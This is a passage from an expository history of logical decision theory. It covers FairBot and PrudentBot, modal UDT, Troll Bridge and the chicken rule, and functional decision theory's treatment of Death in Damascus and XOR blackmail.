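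None of this helps the agent judge other programs. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always chooses Low from the options High, Med and Low, which are worth 3, 2 and 1. They use a proof-searching procedure to find which choice would have been best for that program. PA easily proves that the program doesn't choose Med, so it also proves that choosing Med would have given 3. If the procedure checks Med before High, it recommends Med. The chicken rule prevents this only when an agent reasons about itself, because only then can it refute the proof by acting. Slepnev had noticed in 2010 that his approach would "fail miserably" for an agent reasoning about another agent.

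### Cooperation between programs that are not identical

Löb's theorem can also help an agent. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied programs that play the dilemma once, after each has read the other's source code. Economists had already found a program that cooperates if and only if its opponent's code is identical to its own, so it never loses to a defector. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot and point out that it is brittle, since two CliqueBots that differ only in how they encode formulas as numbers will defect against each other. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but two programs that do this will simulate each other forever.

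Their alternative, FairBot, looks for a proof:

```
def FairBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(FairBot) = C": return C
    else: return D
```

As long as PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This isn't obvious, because it seems just as consistent for neither to find a proof and both to defect. Let A be the sentence "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", and let B be the sentence "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

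1. □A → B and □B → A, by reading the two programs.
2. So □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. By Löb's theorem, A and B.

Both programs find the proof and cooperate. Slepnev proved this first, in an unpublished draft. The argument doesn't require identical code, so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate. They can even use different formal systems. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" will cooperate with one that uses PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent".

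FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so misses a chance to gain by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to take it:

```
def PrudentBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(PrudentBot) = C"
       and PA+1 proves "X(DefectBot) = D": return C
    else: return D
```

PrudentBot cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot, which always defects. To prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot needs PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. FairBot defects because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, but PA cannot prove that no such proof exists without proving its own consistency.

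With the payoffs used earlier for the two copies, the two programs do as follows:

| Opponent | FairBot's act and payoff | PrudentBot's act and payoff |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C, 2 | D, 3 |
| DefectBot | D, 1 | D, 1 |
| FairBot | C, 2 | C, 2 |
| PrudentBot | C, 2 | C, 2 |

Barasz and colleagues use a joke to argue that FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot is not a virtue, as some readers may think. Someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out. The virus could have mutated and put the patient in hospital, where it might have started an outbreak, but it didn't. With suitable payoffs, the virus is a CooperateBot in a prisoner's dilemma, yet nobody concludes that the patient should repay it by going out and infecting some friends.

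PrudentBot isn't the best possible program, even among programs of its kind. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot, which doesn't. Barasz and colleagues gave several reasons why a useful definition of "best" would be hard to find, though they thought programs like TrollBot were unlikely to arise naturally. They also wrote that their theorems showed that a better decision theory was possible, but not that it was practical, since the programs need a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and perhaps intractably long computations.

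The success doesn't depend on infinite computing power. A FairBot that checks only proofs up to some length still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited memory and processing speed.

Proofs can therefore reveal connections between decisions that Dai had no way to calculate. But FairBot acts on a proof about its opponent without comparing the payoffs of cooperating and defecting, so its success is not evidence that "A() = a → U() = u" is the right way to interpret "if I did a, I would get u".

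### When modal UDT is optimal

Barasz and colleagues analysed their programs in *provability logic*, a simple logic whose special symbol is □. It has an algorithm for working out how any two such programs treat each other, and two of the researchers wrote a program to check their results. Slepnev later put his proof-searching agent into the same form, and Fallenstein's tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains the translation. Provability logic is a *modal* logic, so this version became known as modal UDT. In the form used for the main theorems, it works as follows:

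1. Take the best possible outcome.
2. For each act in turn, check whether PA proves that the act leads to this outcome. If so, take the act.
3. If no act passes, repeat step 2 with the next best outcome.
4. If no act passes for any outcome, take a default act.

In the dilemma between copies, the best outcome is worth 3, but Soares and Fallenstein show that neither act provably leads to it, because the copy will match whatever the agent does. Cooperating provably leads to the next-best outcome, worth 2, so the agent cooperates.

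*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* starts from a theorem that, for a large class of problems, modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent could get. The theorem requires the problem to be *provably extensional*, meaning that the outcome provably depends only on which act the agent takes, not on how the agent chose it. The agent must also search for proofs in a strong enough system, which is PA with a true axiom added. In the simplest version, this axiom states which outcome each act leads to.

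The theorem holds because the agent, given the axiom, can prove that the best act leads to the best attainable outcome, so its search never continues to a worse one. The search also can't stop earlier, at an unattainable outcome, because the agent would then take the corresponding act, and a sound system would have proved the false statement that this act leads to that outcome.

The original theorem relies heavily on an axiom that specifies the result of every act. The improved theorem requires only that modal UDT's proof system can prove which act a rival modal decision theory would take and what outcome the rival would get. Modal UDT then does at least as well as that rival. A comment on the post reports that a single, sufficiently strong axiom about consistency can replace the special axioms. The result also holds for the version that uses the chicken rule. But how strong the axiom must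 be still depends on the problem, and every fixed version of modal UDT does badly on some extensional problem.

The theorem also uses "optimal" in a narrow sense. As *Third-person counterfactuals* points out, it means that no other agent would have done better. The theorem doesn't cover what the same agent would have got from a different act, so it leaves the logical counterfactual undefined. Newcomb's problem meets the extensionality condition if the predictor runs the agent's code. It may not if the predictor searches for a proof of what the agent will do, because the contents of box B then depend on what is provable as well as on the act.

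## 2014–2019: counterexamples to proof-based counterfactuals

When a predictor in Newcomb's problem works by searching for proofs, an agent can win less money because it reasons better than the predictor. Slepnev posted a puzzle of this kind in 2011, now known as *agent simulates predictor*. The predictor has much less computing power than the agent, so it can't run the agent's program, but it can reason about the program in general terms. The agent can run the predictor's program, so it finds out what is in box B before it chooses. It then takes both boxes, because doing so is worth $1,000 more whatever box B contains. The predictor foresees this and leaves box B empty.

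*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* sets out a formal version, due to Slepnev. One player can search PA proofs of any length. The other can search only proofs up to some large length N, but it uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that PA is sound. The outcome depends on which player has which ability.

Suppose first that the agent uses ZFC and the predictor uses PA. The agent's search is limited, so it finishes, and PA can prove what the agent returns by tracing the run step by step. ZFC can prove that PA can do this and that PA never proves anything false. The agent therefore has a short proof that the prediction will match its act, whichever act it takes. It proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and takes one box.

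When the two systems are swapped, the agent searches for proofs in PA and the predictor searches in ZFC. The predictor's search is the limited one, so PA can prove what the predictor did. If the predictor filled box B, PA proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and the agent takes both. If the predictor left it empty, PA proves that taking both yields $1,000 and does not prove that taking one yields more, so the agent again takes both. This argument can be proved quickly in ZFC, so the predictor finds a proof that the agent will take both boxes and leaves box B empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

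A commenter suggested that taking both boxes might be right in the second case, because PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent has no grounds for trusting the predictor. The same commenter found it worrying, though, that PA proves "if I take one box, I get nothing" but not "if I take one box, I get a million". An agent that merely lacked information would prove neither statement.

Demski found a way to get the million in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). His agent chooses a whole policy early in its reasoning, when it can't yet work out what the predictor did and can still believe that the prediction will match the policy. But it also has to reason long enough for its beliefs to be sensible, and Demski had no principled way of picking the moment to choose. He called the method "just a dirty trick which doesn't provide any insight".

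### Worlds in which the agent plays chicken

Fallenstein found a problem in which the chicken rule makes an agent choose badly. Act 2 always pays 5. Act 1 pays 10, unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take act 1, in which case it pays 0. PA is sound, so it can't prove that an agent won't take an action that the agent does take. An agent that simply takes act 1 therefore gets 10, but modal UDT takes act 2 and gets 5.

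The reason is that a proof-based agent uses models of PA as its possible worlds. A *model* of PA is a mathematical structure that satisfies its axioms, and there are many because PA leaves some sentences undecided. The ordinary whole numbers are one model, and PA proves a sentence exactly when it is true in every model. A proof-based agent therefore expects an act to yield u when U() returns u in every model in which the agent takes that act. If there were no such model, every claim about the act's result would be trivially true. The chicken rule guarantees that there is at least one.

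Unfortunately, the chicken rule also determines what these models are like. Because the agent really takes act 2, it takes act 1 only in nonstandard models, where the sentence "PA proves that the agent doesn't take act 1" is true although no actual proof exists. The chicken rule makes the agent take act 1 in those models. (Modal UDT plays chicken implicitly, through its search order.) Act 1 pays 0 in exactly the same models, so PA proves that act 1 yields 0, and the agent takes act 2 for a payoff of 5.

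Fallenstein considered whether this failure was serious. For any agent, one can write an "evil" problem that punishes whoever acts as that agent does, so a single failure is weak evidence against an agent. The counterexample also applies only to agents that use PA, although one could write a similar problem for agents that use a stronger system.

Fallenstein was bothered that the agent has no sign that anything is wrong. In a problem that rewards act 1 if PA is consistent and act 2 if it isn't, modal UDT can't prove what either act leads to, so nobody should expect it to choose well. In Fallenstein's problem, however, it proves exactly one payoff for each act. By the theory's own standard, the agent has all the information it needs and chooses optimally.

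### Short proofs and backward causes

Garrabrant reported a conjecture from a MIRI workshop about how to tell real counterfactuals from spurious ones. Participants nicknamed it the "trolljecture". Suppose PA proves both "if φ, then ψ" and "if φ, then not ψ", as it will whenever it can prove that φ is false. The conjecture was that if the first proof is much shorter, ψ is a real counterfactual consequence of φ. This seems to work in the five-and-ten problem. One can prove that taking the $10 yields $10 by reading a line or two of U's code, whereas a proof that it yields nothing must first establish that the agent won't take it. Garrabrant deliberately kept the conjecture informal, since an exact definition of "real counterfactual consequence" would already have solved much of the problem.

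Eisenstat, another MIRI researcher, refuted it in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. His world and agent are very short:

```
def U():
    if A() == 2: return 5
    return 10 if PA is consistent, otherwise 0

def A():
    return 1 if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10", otherwise 2
```

The agent takes act 1 only if it can prove that act 1 pays 10. It can't, because the 10 depends on PA's consistency, so it takes act 2 and gets 5. Anyone who believes that PA is consistent would say that act 1 would have paid 10. But PA proves that it would have paid 0:

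1. Suppose that A() = 1 and that U() is not 0.
2. Then PA is consistent, because otherwise U() would be 0.
3. The agent returns 1 only if its search succeeds, so PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10".
4. PA can verify that this proof exists, so it also proves that A() = 1, and therefore that U() = 10.
5. PA is consistent and proves everything supposed in step 1, so adding that supposition to PA causes no contradiction. PA with the supposition added has therefore proved its own consistency.
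6. By Gödel's result, PA with the supposition added is inconsistent. So PA proves that if A() = 1, then U() = 0.

PA has no proof of the opposite claim, that act 1 would not yield 0, because PA can't rule out its own inconsistency. If PA were inconsistent, the agent's search would succeed trivially, and the agent would take act 1 and get 0. A proof that exists counts as shorter than one that doesn't, so the conjecture implies that the agent would have got 0 if it had taken act 1. It also implies that arithmetic would then have been inconsistent.

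In a variant, the agent searches only proofs up to length n. Both proofs exist, but the wrong one, that act 1 yields 0, is shorter. Its length grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n. PA also proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10", since a trace of the agent's computation shows that it takes act 2. This proof must be longer than n, because the agent would have acted on a shorter one.

Eisenstat thought that the proof itself gave a reason to trust intuitions about inconsistent arithmetic here, though someone might object that such intuitions aren't worth much. Step 3 infers from the agent's act that its proof search succeeded, but the search causes the act, so the argument runs "causally backwards". The inference is valid and would be a good one for somebody watching the agent, but it isn't what people mean when they ask what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Pearl's surgery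 blocks inferences of this kind, and Eisenstat concluded that nobody yet had a good equivalent for logic.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* revived the conjecture with a measure of distance between statements, again based on proof lengths. Eisenstat found a counterexample to that version too.

### Troll Bridge

Eisenstat's best-known counterexample began as another argument against proof-length counterfactuals. For some time it existed only as abstract mathematics, which made it hard to understand and look up. Demski introduced it fully in *Troll Bridge* (2019), crediting Eisenstat with the results and, with less certainty, Benson-Tilsen with the story.

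An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow up the bridge with the agent on it if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. The agent can also avoid the bridge and wade through a stream, which is a worse route but better than an explosion. In the purely logical version, the agent reasons in PA and the troll's test is whether PA is inconsistent:

| What happens | Utility |
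|---|---|
| The agent crosses and PA is consistent | +10 |
| The agent stays off the bridge | 0 |
| The agent crosses and PA is inconsistent | −10 |

The agent uses modal UDT, which gets the five-and-ten problem right, and its default act is not to cross.

Let T be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the utility is −10". PA can reason about the agent as follows:

1. Suppose that PA proves T.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
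3. According to its code, the agent crosses only if PA has proved that crossing yields 10 or that crossing yields 0.
4. Crossing can't yield two different utilities. Since PA has proved T as well, it proves that the agent doesn't cross.
5. A false premise implies anything, so PA also proves that crossing yields 10. The agent crosses whenever such a proof exists, and PA can check that it does, so PA proves that the agent crosses.
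6. PA has now proved that the agent crosses and that it doesn't. PA is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and the utility is −10.
7. Steps 2 to 6 show that if the agent crosses, the utility is −10. This is T. So if PA proves T, then T is true.
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves T.

The agent also proves that staying off the bridge yields 0, so it stays off. (Demski's wording applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. A commenter pointed out that this isn't valid in general. Supposing the proof first and the crossing second avoids the difficulty.)

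Demski objected to the agent's reasoning rather than its decision not to cross the bridge. The bridge stands only if the agent's logic is consistent, and an agent that acts only on proof can't safely cross because it can't prove that consistency. It should be unsure what would happen if it crossed. Instead, it is certain that the bridge would blow up, and it reasons as though walking forward could make arithmetic inconsistent.

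A reader noticed that the argument fails if the agent's default is to cross. Demski replied that this was hardly reassuring, since an agent's good sense shouldn't depend on what it does when its search finds nothing. Demski also thought a similar proof would work if the troll blew up the bridge whenever the agent crossed by default, as well as when PA is inconsistent. In that version, the agent no longer reasons as if it controlled arithmetic, but it still refuses to cross because crossing would be a sign that it had reasoned badly.

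### The real smoking lesion

Demski concluded that proof-based decision theory is essentially a version of EDT. Both theories evaluate an act by adding "I do this" to what the agent already believes and seeing what follows. The agent treats its own act as if it had observed it. Demski came to call Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion", because the two problems match closely:

| | Smoking lesion | Troll Bridge |
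|---|---|---|
| Possible hidden fault | A lesion in the arteries | An inconsistency in the agent's logic |
| What the fault makes the agent do | Smoke | Cross |
| Harm the fault causes | Cancer | The troll blows up the bridge |
| What the agent decides | Not to smoke | Not to cross |

In both problems, the agent avoids an act because taking it would be bad news about the agent. The comparison supports Eisenstat's diagnosis, since an agent that infers the lesion from smoking also reasons from effect to cause. But an analogy can't show that EDT fails at the bridge, so Demski also described a version of the bridge problem in which the agent uses probabilities.

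This agent assigns probability zero to anything its logic refutes. If P(cross) = 0, it crosses, and if P(not cross) = 0, it stays. This is the chicken rule in probabilistic form, and it prevents the 0/0 that EDT would otherwise run into. In every other case, the agent takes the act with the higher conditional expected utility and stays if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because P(cross) = 0. Let T again be the sentence that crossing yields −10:

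1. Suppose that the agent's logic proves T.
2. The agent is then certain of T, so it values crossing at −10 and staying at 0.
3. Suppose that it crosses anyway. Expected utility can't be the reason, so P(cross) must have been 0.
4. This is the troll's condition, so the bridge blows up.
5. So if T has a proof, T is true. By Löb's theorem, T has a proof.

The agent still doesn't cross the bridge, although using probabilities should let it take a calculated risk, which an agent that acts only on proof can't do. It can't be sure that its logic is consistent, but it could judge that it probably is. If the agent thought it 99% likely that it would get across safely and gain 10, and the penalty for being blown up were only 0.000001, crossing would be worth about 9.9. The agent never makes this calculation, because it is already certain that crossing would end in an explosion. Step 2 works for any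 penalty above zero, so even one this small keeps the agent off the bridge.

Some readers expected ordinary uncertainty about logic to solve the problem, since an agent that hasn't found the proof might cross because it thinks crossing will probably turn out well. Demski replied that the agent doesn't have to know every consequence of its beliefs. It only has to accept the proofs it finds and eventually find this one, which is short. One reader objected that if "provable" means provable in PA, a limited agent may cross before it finds the proof. If it means "findable by this agent", then the agent can find only finitely many proofs, and Löb's theorem in its usual form no longer applies. Demski referred the reader to Critch's theorem for bounded agents, and acknowledged that the argument then needs further assumptions about how the agent searches for proofs.

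### Learning by crossing

It seems as though the agent could just cross, see that nothing happens, and stop worrying. Designers of learning systems often make them try acts at random for this reason. Demski argued that such *exploration* is a close relative of the chicken rule, and listed the intermediate forms:

- If you prove that you won't take an act, take it.
- If you give an act probability zero, take it.
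- If you give an act a probability below some small number ε, take it.
- With probability ε, take the act at random.

The first two rules are the same for an agent that assigns probability zero to exactly the statements it can refute. The third extends the rule to acts so rare that the agent has little experience of them, and the fourth uses randomness from outside the agent. The chicken rule lets an agent reason sensibly about every act, while exploration lets it collect data on each one. But an agent that crosses on a random impulse isn't crossing because it is a good idea, so the troll counts that as a dumb reason too.

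Demski therefore had the troll blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses while exploring, as well as when PA is inconsistent. If the agent crosses in a round where it has proved that crossing is bad, it is either exploring or following the chicken rule, and the bridge blows up. A proof that crossing is bad would therefore imply that crossing is bad, so by Löb's theorem the agent can again prove that crossing is bad.

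The result is stranger for an agent based on logical induction, a 2016 method that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences by running a market among betting strategies. The agent might cross safely for a long time, collecting +10 each round, until it finds the proof, after which it never deliberately crosses again. Demski stated this result without giving the derivation.

A *reinforcement learning* agent, which learns from rewards and does no logical reasoning, can also fail to cross. If it crosses only while exploring, the bridge blows up every time, so it learns to stay away. But if it starts by expecting crossing to be good, it crosses deliberately, gets a reward of +10, and keeps crossing. Its failure depends on its initial expectations, whereas the logical agent becomes certain that crossing will blow up the bridge, whatever it expected initially.

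A harsher troll could blow up the bridge unless the agent already has a record of successful crossings. No learner would ever get across, because it could only build that record by crossing. Demski didn't count this as a real Troll Bridge either. He pointed out in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) that the agent can't succeed whatever it does, so its refusal to cross isn't crazy.

### Why the chicken rule can't simply go

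All these versions of Troll Bridge use some form of the chicken rule, but dropping the rule would bring back the spurious proofs it is meant to stop, and the agent would take the $5 again. Demski thought that spurious proofs were a much more common danger than trolls. Under Benson-Tilsen's theorem, simple proof-searching agents also had no alternative to the rule.

So an agent fails at the bridge if it uses the chicken rule and at five-and-ten if it doesn't. Demski thought researchers could either find an entirely different way to reject spurious proofs, which might take a full theory of logical counterfactuals, or accept that some agents will always be vulnerable to this kind of argument. Proof-length counterfactuals were one attempt at the first option, but they in effect generalise the chicken rule, so Troll Bridge defeats them too.

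### Is refusing to cross a mistake?

One commenter disagreed that the agent had gone wrong, and restated its reasoning in a way that sounds quite sensible. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It has then proved that it is consistent, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. So the bridge will blow up, and the agent had better not cross.

Demski answered with the example of a chess player who could force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. The player reasons that only bad players endanger their queens, and that a bad player would bungle the checkmate, so the move must fail. This is backwards, because the player should work out where a move leads before deciding whether it is a bad player's move.

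The commenter objected that a player whose skill varies from day to day might reasonably treat a dumb-looking move as a sign of a bad day, and be careful about what comes next. Demski conceded this, but still thought it was crazy to call a move dumb because bad moves would follow it, when the only reason to expect bad moves was that the first one was dumb. He could imagine deciding that the proof-based agent was reasoning sensibly, since it can never cross as a calculated risk. But he thought the reasoning of the probabilistic agent, which can take that risk, was "completely wrong".

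Another defence accepts that the agent controls whether PA is consistent. If an agent does something that its source code implies it won't do, then arithmetic is inconsistent. An agent that reasons only with PA has no grounds for dismissing this possibility. Demski didn't find this absurd in itself, but he objected that the agent believes the bridge would collapse only because it already believes this, and that agents who think this way do badly.

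Supporters of proof-based theory who argued this way also called the problem unfair, because they didn't think the agent's reason for staying off the bridge was dumb. Demski agreed that this was the crux. He thought the troll had to use a standard that the theory's supporters would accept, such as the consistency of the logic they recommend. He rejected a commenter's general standard, under which crossing is dumb if there is a proof that crossing is bad, because it assumes that agents ought to judge acts by such proofs, which is the point in dispute.

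The same commenter proposed that an EDT agent protect itself by not thinking too hard. It could reason that it is usually sensible, expect to get across, and stop there. Demski replied that the agent would need a way to decide when to stop. The dangerous proof is short, so the agent would have to stop early, when its beliefs are usually poor. He also didn't think the agent could find the proof and then erase it from memory. The choice to erase it would depend on what the agent had found, and the agent might work out what it had forgotten from the different path its reasoning had taken.

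Demski was more sympathetic to the view that Troll Bridge demands too much of a theory of counterfactuals. He didn't expect the problem to come up often. The practical examples he could think of involved alien superintelligences trolling an AI built by humans, which he said was not high on his list of concerns. He valued the problem as a test because it is easier to see what a theory implies in a simple, outlandish case than in a complicated, realistic one. This is a fair defence of the example, though it leaves open how much a theory should give up to pass the test.

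### Loosening the tie between proof and belief

The Troll Bridge proof works only if a proof that crossing leads to disaster would make the agent believe it. *Passing Troll Bridge* describes an agent for which such a proof may not produce that belief. It uses the version of the problem in *Musings on Exploration*, where crossing safely gives a utility of 1 and staying gives 0.5. The troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent is exploring, which gives a utility of 0.

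The agent gets its probabilities from a market like the one in logical induction. Traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if a sentence is true, and the share's price is the sentence's probability. In the standard design, each trader has a budget that limits how much it can lose. But a bet on a proved sentence can't lose money, so the budget doesn't limit the size of the bet. Once a proof appears that crossing leads to an explosion, some trader can bet an enormous sum on the proved sentence and outweigh the traders who disagree. The agent then believes the proof and stays off the bridge, as the argument from Löb's theorem requires.

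The modified market limits how many shares a trader can move at once, even on a proved sentence. The designer also adds a rich trader, the "enforcer", which bets that crossing will succeed. It starts buying when the price falls below 51 cents, and by 50.5 cents it will spend everything it has. As long as the enforcer's money lasts, the agent values crossing at more than 0.505 and staying at 0.5, so it crosses. Each safe crossing pays the enforcer and costs the traders who bet against it. If a proof of disaster did appear, the agent would not believe it, so the argument that such a proof must exist fails.

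The proof is incomplete. It assumes that news of explosions doesn't reach the market sooner than news of safe crossings. It also relies on a plausible but unproved claim about gambling, that a player with favourable odds and a large enough initial fortune will very probably never fall behind an opponent. The modified market isn't strictly a logical inductor, because a trader that increases its bets quickly enough could exploit it, but it keeps all the properties the original paper proved.

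*Passing Troll Bridge* calls the solution "horribly hacky" and predicts that the true one will work without exploration. A larger drawback is that the enforcer bets on crossing because its designer already knew that crossing was the right answer. In 2021, Demski granted that loose reasoning of this kind can block the proof, but only "fortuitously". By then he wanted agents to learn counterfactuals from experience instead of deducing them.

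## 2015–2019: functional decision theory and its critics

Pearl's surgery blocks the kind of backwards inference that misled the agents in Eisenstat's counterexamples. But surgery works on causes and effects, whereas a program's output is a mathematical fact. Yudkowsky had put such a fact into a causal graph in 2009. Over the next eight years, he and others at MIRI developed the idea into *functional decision theory* (FDT), which they wrote up for academic philosophers.

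### A node for the algorithm

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014, reissued 2015) combines TDT's extra node, which represents the output of the agent's algorithm, with UDT's choice of whole policies. The agent sets this node to each policy in turn, works out what changes downstream, and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. In a prisoner's dilemma between copies of the agent, arrows run from this node to both players' acts, so the agent cooperates.

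An agent that chooses whole policies but leaves its algorithm out of the causal graph can still go wrong, as in a case called *retro blackmail*. A researcher has an AI's original source code and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the AI will pay. Before the researcher decides, the AI can rewrite itself so that it never pays. A CDT agent doesn't rewrite itself, because the researcher is predicting from the old code, and in a causal graph nothing the AI does now affects what the old code would do. If the old code would pay, the researcher will release the virus anyway, and the AI would then be better off able to pay. An agent that intervenes on its algorithm reasons that the researcher's copy will decide as it does, so it rewrites itself and the researcher doesn't release the virus.

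As with TDT, drawing the graph is the hard part, because whoever draws it must already know which facts depend on the agent's algorithm. The other player might run the same algorithm in a different programming language or in a deliberately obscured form. Even a reliable way to find exact copies wouldn't be enough. If the other player does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, the graph should show that player's act depending on both the agent's algorithm and a source of randomness. Other programs' outputs may correlate with the agent's choice even if those programs don't refer to its algorithm.

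Using the graph is also a problem. In their paper on counterpossible reasoning, Soares and Fallenstein point out that nobody had defined how a change at one logical node should spread to the others. A finished graph, with rules for using it, would already contain the answers to the agent's counterfactual questions.

### The formula and what it leaves out

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) introduced FDT to philosophers, and Yudkowsky and Soares gave a longer account the same year. The central idea is *subjunctive dependence*. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of two physical systems subjunctively depends on a function if both systems compute it. For example, two calculators working on the same sum are connected in this way. If both happen to be pink, their colours are not connected, because one would still be pink if the other's owner had bought a green calculator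 instead.

When an FDT agent imagines acting differently, it changes everything that subjunctively depends on the output of its decision function, and holds the rest fixed:

FDT value of a = Σ P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) × U(a, s)

Here s ranges over the possible states of the world, and U(a, s) is the utility of doing a in state s. P is the agent's probabilities, and G is its graph. *do* is Pearl's surgery on the graph, and FDT(P, G) is the node for the output of the agent's decision procedure when it runs on P and G. CDT's formula uses do(Act = a) instead.

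Yudkowsky and Soares first wrote the formula with a more general operator, *true*(φ), which would give the probabilities to use when supposing that the sentence φ is true. They didn't know how to define it, so they required the graph as an input instead. They acknowledged a "lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning" and called this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They thought that how to infer the graph from observation and experiment was perhaps the largest open problem in the theory. Soares and Levinstein added that FDT also needs an account of when two algorithms are similar, since a predictor may run only a rough approximation of the agent. They thought the dependencies were clear enough in the problems their own paper discussed.

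Yudkowsky and Soares explain why an agent can't avoid impossible suppositions by asking what would happen if it used a *different* decision function, even though using a different one is possible. The predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts the function the agent really uses. For the prediction to match the act, the agent must imagine the predictor responding as if that function behaved differently, which is the same impossible supposition it was trying to avoid.

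FDT agents also handle observations in an unusual way. Suppose that both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, and that the predictor filled box B if and only if she predicted that the player would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing box B full. CDT and EDT agents who see the million take both boxes. An FDT agent intervenes on the node for what its procedure returns *given a full box*, and this node also affects whether the box is full. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent takes both boxes whenever box B is empty, the expected values are:

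Take one box on seeing it full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Take both boxes on seeing it full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So the agent leaves the $1,000, even though it can see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares admit this looks strange but point out that the problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, where many people think one should pay.

### Death in Damascus

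Soares and Levinstein based their case against CDT on a story that Gibbard and Harper had made famous among philosophers. Death meets you in Damascus and tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Survival is worth $1,000 to you. Death, a perfect predictor, predicted yesterday which city you would be in, and he must go there.

Suppose a CDT agent is 90% sure that she will stay, and so 90% sure that Death will be in Damascus. She treats his location as fixed:

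Stay: 0.1 × $1,000 = $100

Flee: 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899

She therefore prefers to flee. But as she becomes more confident that she will flee, she also becomes more confident that Death will be in Aleppo, and staying starts to look better. On the philosopher James Joyce's account, she settles at a 50.05% probability of staying, where she is indifferent between the two. If she then picks a city with a mental coin toss, Death will have predicted the result, so she dies either way, and nearly half the time she also pays $1 for the journey. An FDT agent reasons that if her procedure returned "flee", Death would be in Aleppo. Fleeing is therefore worth −$1 and staying is worth $0, so she stays.

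A wasted dollar is a weak objection to CDT, but the philosopher Arif Ahmed described a variant with a more serious loss. Travel is now free, and someone offers the agent a truly random coin for $1. Death can't predict how the coin will land, so using it to choose a city gives her an even chance of survival. A CDT agent values buying the coin at 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499. Because she treats Death's location as independent of her choice, she always values at least one of the cities at $500 or more, so she turns down the coin and dies. An FDT agent values each city at $0 and buys the coin.

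Some defenders of CDT reject Joyce's account, so Soares and Levinstein added a case that doesn't depend on it. In this case, you can also climb Mount Olympus for $1,001, and if you die there, you get to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501.

| Your choice | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
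| Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death goes, either city pays more than Olympus, so an agent following causal decision theory (CDT) never climbs Olympus. But Death always goes where the agent goes, so the only possible payoffs are $0 in either city and $500 on Olympus, and an agent following functional decision theory (FDT) therefore climbs.

According to MIRI's announcement of this work, *New paper* (2017), FDT outperforms all earlier theories in every problem that Soares and Levinstein consider. That claim is too strong, because an EDT agent, like an FDT agent, stays in Damascus, buys the coin and climbs the mountain. Soares and Levinstein say that the EDT agent does so for the wrong reason, and they needed a different case to show why that matters.

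### XOR blackmail

You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how you would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. She sends the letter if exactly one of two things is true: the house is sound and you will pay, or the house has termites and you won't. (XOR is the logician's name for "exactly one of the two".) The letter explains all this. For simplicity, suppose that the predictor never makes a mistake:

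| Your response to a letter | House has termites | House is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter; you lose $1,000,000 | Letter; you lose $1,000 |
| Refuse | Letter; you lose $1,000,000 | No letter; you lose nothing |

An EDT agent who receives the letter decides to pay. If she pays, the house must be sound and she loses $1,000, but if she refuses, it must have termites and she loses $1,000,000.

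An FDT agent compares whole rows. Her procedure's output affects when the letter comes, but it doesn't affect the termites. If p is the probability of termites, her expected losses are:

Pay: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

Refuse: p × $1,000,000

She refuses. In the version that Soares and Fallenstein first published, the victim is an AI that trades shares. It faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the demand is for $100 million. An AI that pays loses $100.2 million on average, and one that refuses loses $0.6 million.

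This is a stronger case against EDT than the smoking lesion, because the EDT agent pays even if she knows exactly how she reasons. A CDT agent refuses, though she has to imagine that if she had paid, the letter would still have come and a perfect predictor would have been wrong.

However, the EDT agent pays only because she updates on the letter before choosing. If she chose her policy beforehand, using ordinary conditional probabilities, she would compare the same two rows and refuse to pay. XOR blackmail therefore doesn't show that an updateless agent needs a graph.

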